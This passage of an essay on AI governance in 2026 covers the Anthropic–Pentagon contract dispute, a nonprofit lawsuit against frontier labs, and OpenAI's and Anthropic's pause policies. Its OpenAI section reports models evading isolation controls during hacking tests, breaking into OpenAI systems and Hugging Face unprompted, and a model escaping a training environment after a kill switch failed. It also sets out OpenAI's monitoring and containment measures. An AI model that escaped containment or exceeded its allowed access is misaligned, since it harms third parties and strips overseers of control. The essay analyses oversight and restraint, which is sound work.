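Two disputes of 2026 were about who may give orders to the companies. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the American military on terms that forbade their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

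Both sides had a serious claim. By Guardini's reasoning, a company cannot sell a powerful system and then say that its use is the customer's business. But the American government answers to voters who can remove it, and nobody outside Anthropic can vote on the company's contract terms. Leo's objection to a few people building their own morality into AI applies to Anthropic, even if readers agree with the two limits.

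The Pentagon's standard of lawful use is less democratic than it sounds, because where Congress has not decided, "any lawful use" mostly means whatever the department chooses. No American law bans autonomous weapons, for example, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on human judgment over them. The government was free to take its business elsewhere, but it went further and declared the company a security risk.

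On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed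 pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A developer that keeps some control over its model can correct a fault or prevent a misuse, so it bears more responsibility for what the model does. If that control is a danger to the customer, as the majority's reasoning implies, developers have a reason to give it up. If they did, the Pentagon alone would have to answer for a system that even its makers only partly understand.

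### The November lawsuit

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. Public Citizen announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026); the other plaintiffs are the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

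The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute that consumers have often used against misleading advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices they call unlawful, including using AI systems to improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence. The complaint also quotes the companies' own executives on how dangerous the technology could be. An executive who has said publicly that a product might cause a catastrophe can hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen one, so Matthias's excuse is much harder for him to use.

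No court had ruled on the allegations when the groups sued, and the case may fail before a judge considers any of this. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The law lets a judge order a company to stop the practice or return money, but not to pay damages to people it has harmed, so it provides only part of what answering for power would require.

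The groups are not elected either, and a judge in San Francisco would be deciding about models that people use all over the world. But the companies make these decisions now without having to hear the other side or publish their reasons. A judge has to do both, and a higher court can overturn the decision. A farmer in Kenya would have no more say in the judge's decision than in the companies', but he could find out who made it and why.

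## Can AI developers and states restrain a power they already have?

The four nonprofits are asking a judge to stop companies that could stop on their own. Guardini called that ability "power over power" and counted leaving a power unused as one way of governing it. During 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has confirmed part of what the nonprofits allege about July. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

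OpenAI responded by halting research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's preparedness framework, its written policy on severe risks, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

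Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said that the new security work had brought great cost and delay. Monitoring alone takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If the monitors raise a top-priority alarm, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

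By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, given the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the model's release rather than shelving it.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be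 hard to make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the containment for holes. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before staff may use it and another before its release.

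OpenAI showed real restraint, to its own detriment. But its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a quarter of the 3.6 months it now takes for the length of tasks AI can finish to double. Both pauses came after models had escaped, whereas the biologists who paused their work before the Asilomar conference did so before anyone was harmed. OpenAI also paused in order to resume safely, so nobody knows whether it would give up a model permanently.

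The preparedness framework is better evidence of power over power than the length of the pauses, because OpenAI's staff had written down in advance when they would slow down, and then did so. Guardini worried about whether people would be willing to stop. He did not discuss the difficulty OpenAI faced, which was that it was willing to stop but its kill switch failed.

### Anthropic takes back a promise

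Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards if its models reached certain dangerous abilities. The company accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" to keep that promise (quoted in PC Gamer). On 24 February 2026 it dropped the commitment in a third version of the policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update yet.

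Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and better models exist by the time such trials end. The company could not persuade others to act on this evidence, and governments had become more interested in growth and competition. It also thought that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, citing for example a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

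Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose, and it deserves some credit for openly backing away from the promise instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself non-binding public safety goals and commits to publishing a report on its risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable can already make such an argument, it will wait until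 it can match them.

Neither promise commits Anthropic to delay in the hard case, a close race with a careless rival. A company far ahead of its rivals can wait without losing its lead, and a company whose rivals are all careful loses little by being careful too. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic (2026)), but every other company has the same freedom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely instead on arguments that it finds reasonable.

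The change matters most at the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which the policy sets at the point where AI could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signers include safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, and Steven Pinker, who is much more optimistic about moral progress than Guardini was. According to the centre's newsletter,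 the statement had more than a thousand signatures within a week.

Anthropic's February explanation answers the complaint about the promise fairly well, since a company should not promise what it can't do, but it doesn't address the complaint about racing. The statement's description probably fits every frontier developer, though, since none scored higher than Anthropic's C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index.

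### Why people who accept the diagnosis keep building

Four weeks before Anthropic changed its policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own version of the diagnosis in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it. He asks readers to imagine a country of fifty million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in a data centre in about 2027. He thinks this would alarm a national security adviser and should alarm everyone else. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

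Guardini also compared technology to an adolescent, but he thought people were immature too. Amodei starts with systems, which brings him closer to Leo XIV's list of norms, safeguards and institutions. By the end he is closer to Guardini, and says that our survival will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". He asks those nearest the technology to tell the truth about it, and expects that people will later have to risk their incomes and even their safety to stand on principle. Guardini would have agreed, and would have asked what had prepared these people to do it.

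Despite believing all this, Amodei argues that stopping AI development, or even slowing it much, is "fundamentally untenable". He says the recipe is so simple that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to make them stop.

Developers also have more ordinary motives. Amodei says that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, and that this "glittering prize" makes restraint very hard to impose. Quartz remarks that he delivered his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei's colleague Chris Olah had named pride and ambition, as well as money, as motives.

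Greed is only part of the explanation, because many developers sincerely expect AI to do a great deal of good. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should give people more power over their own lives. They treat this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. A doctor might likewise prescribe a strong drug but limit the dose. Delay could also harm people who are ill now, if AI would have found a treatment in time to help them.

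Amodei's claim about rivals weakens this defence of his company, though. If others would build the same models nearly as fast, the treatments would also arrive nearly as fast without Anthropic. Anthropic's best remaining reason for taking part is that it will be more careful than its rivals and will influence them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, which is some evidence of that influence. But if other companies follow Anthropic's example, they may also follow it when it relaxes its commitments.

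### The argument from competition

Anthropic makes the best case for keeping up with careless rivals in the introduction to its new policy. It argues that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If one stops to add safeguards while the others continue without any, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The one that stopped will fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world may be less safe than if it had continued. The argument does not depend on greed, so a charity would face the same choice.

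The choice can be put in numbers, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful leader continues. If it stops and a careless rival takes over, the chance rises to 12 per cent, but if its pause persuades the others to stop as well, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Let *p* be the probability that the others follow. Pausing is then safer when

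4*p* + 12(1 − *p*) < 10,

which means when *p* is more than one in four. If the rival is only slightly worse than the leader, so that its taking over would raise the chance to 11 per cent, pausing is safer when *p* is more than one in seven.

The argument from competition can be correct, because pausing alone does harm if nobody would follow and the rival really is reckless. But it depends on estimates that nobody can check, usually made by people who profit from one of the answers. A chief executive who slightly overrates his own company's care and slightly underrates his rivals' willingness to stop will tend to conclude that he has to continue.

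His rivals can make the same calculation. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Each time, people worried about a less careful developer and started another one. A Chinese laboratory can say it must keep up with the Americans. They can't all be more careful than their rivals, so an argument that permits every one of them to continue is poor evidence that any particular one should.

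Even if pausing alone is futile, keeping up with competitors isn't necessarily enough. When fishermen are emptying a lake, one who stays home gains nothing, which is a reason for them all to agree on a limit. Anthropic accepts this and recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their proofs are good enough. Its sincerity can be judged by how hard it works for such rules when they would cost it money. Amodei says the company has pushed hard for controls on chip exports and for "judicious regulation". Its support for regulation of itself is the better evidence, because controls on chips sold to China mostly cost other companies money.

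The argument also treats other people's choices as if they were outside anyone's control, though each new model needs directors who approve the budget and engineers who agree to do the work, and any of them could refuse. Amodei writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and perhaps from the moment they controlled fire. Guardini had made a similar mistake in his letters from Lake Como. OpenAI's pauses are a small but useful counterexample. By November, its GPT-6.2 Astra was again one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index, though a year-long pause might have ended differently.

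### Agreements between companies and between states

OpenAI has begun to ask AI developers to agree on limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits in November, using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

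Perplexity is useful because different companies can measure it on the same text. But much of the recent progress has come from training models to reason towards right answers, and such training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use other tests too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided the threshold or how a developer would pass. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expects the company to find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also breach competition law unless governments approve it.

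The history of nuclear testing suggests that an agreement might last if each party can detect violations by the others. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop its tests, having just finished a large series. By November the United States and Britain had stopped too. This informal pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

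Training an AI model is more like an underground nuclear test, since outsiders can't easily see what is going on inside a data centre. But data centres are large, and very few factories can make the most advanced chips. Amodei's plan relies on that scarcity. He wants to deny autocracies chips for a few years so that democracies can build AI more carefully and still win "comfortably". He also says there is no meaningful way to enforce a mutual halt. Yet if one government can keep chips from another for years, chips are scarce and traceable enough to help inspectors verify a treaty. Tracking chips would not be enough by itself, and Amodei thinks the advantage would disappear once China could make its own.

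In paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV asks people to "disarm" AI. PPC Land reports that he chose the word deliberately and said, when presenting the letter, that the moment needed words capable of "awakening consciences". Taken seriously, his call conflicts with Amodei's plan, in which safety depends on the right countries having the stronger AI. Amodei admits that democracies could also use the tools they need against autocracies on their own citizens. But Leo's call leaves open what a government should do if its rival keeps arming. Leo needs the inspectors as much as Altman does, though appealing to conscience might at least make a government willing to let them in.

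In a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which he warned might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China, the countries that matter most, both belong to the G20 and so would take part in the discussions.

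The Compact's four aims don't include a limit on how capable AI may become. Disclosure and independent checks would still be worth having, because countries can't agree on a limit until they can find out what the others are doing. Burnham's own restraint is less impressive so far. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reports that he wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. A government that waits for other countries before it binds its own companies is also using the argument from competition.

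### What character adds to rules

A rival can check compliance with rules and treaties, which gives them a great advantage over the training in character that Guardini wanted. A Chinese official can count an American company's chips, but he would be foolish to give up a weapon because its chief executive seemed humble, since he cannot verify the man's character. Training people also takes years, while OpenAI had to decide within days what to do about Hugging Face.

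Still, in several cases in 2026 the rules did not settle what to do. Anthropic's thresholds were so ambiguous that its staff had to judge whether their models had passed them. People in that position can easily see what they want to see, especially when a pause would cost their employer billions. Anthropic says it took the cautious reading in such cases, but its policy could not have forced it to. Guardini's asceticism is partly practice in noticing when one is mistaking a wish for a judgment, and safety researchers need that practice as much as monks do.

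OpenAI's 30-minute rule is well designed because it makes pausing the default. But someone still has to follow it when stopping may waste weeks of work and the alarm is probably false. Asceticism originally meant exercise, and companies could apply it in that sense by requiring staff to practise halting expensive runs solely to get used to it. Pilots rehearse emergencies for the same reason. Guardini would have thought it more important to train executives to give up something they badly want, but no frontier developer is known to do this.

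Character matters most where a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's board could drop its 2023 promise without asking anyone outside the company, and OpenAI can change its preparedness framework in the same way. Until a law or treaty replaces them, such promises depend on the people who made them. Such a law would also need supporters, and a chief executive who asks for binding limits while his company is ahead gives up a real advantage when no rule requires him to.

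Training in character would therefore help in ways that rules and treaties cannot, though less than Guardini hoped. It would help people keep the rules honestly, judge cases the rules do not settle, and accept the losses an agreement requires. But a conscientious developer would still need another way to know whether its rivals had stopped. Guardini also left little evidence that his methods would produce enough such people, so a government would be unwise to wait for them before starting inspections.
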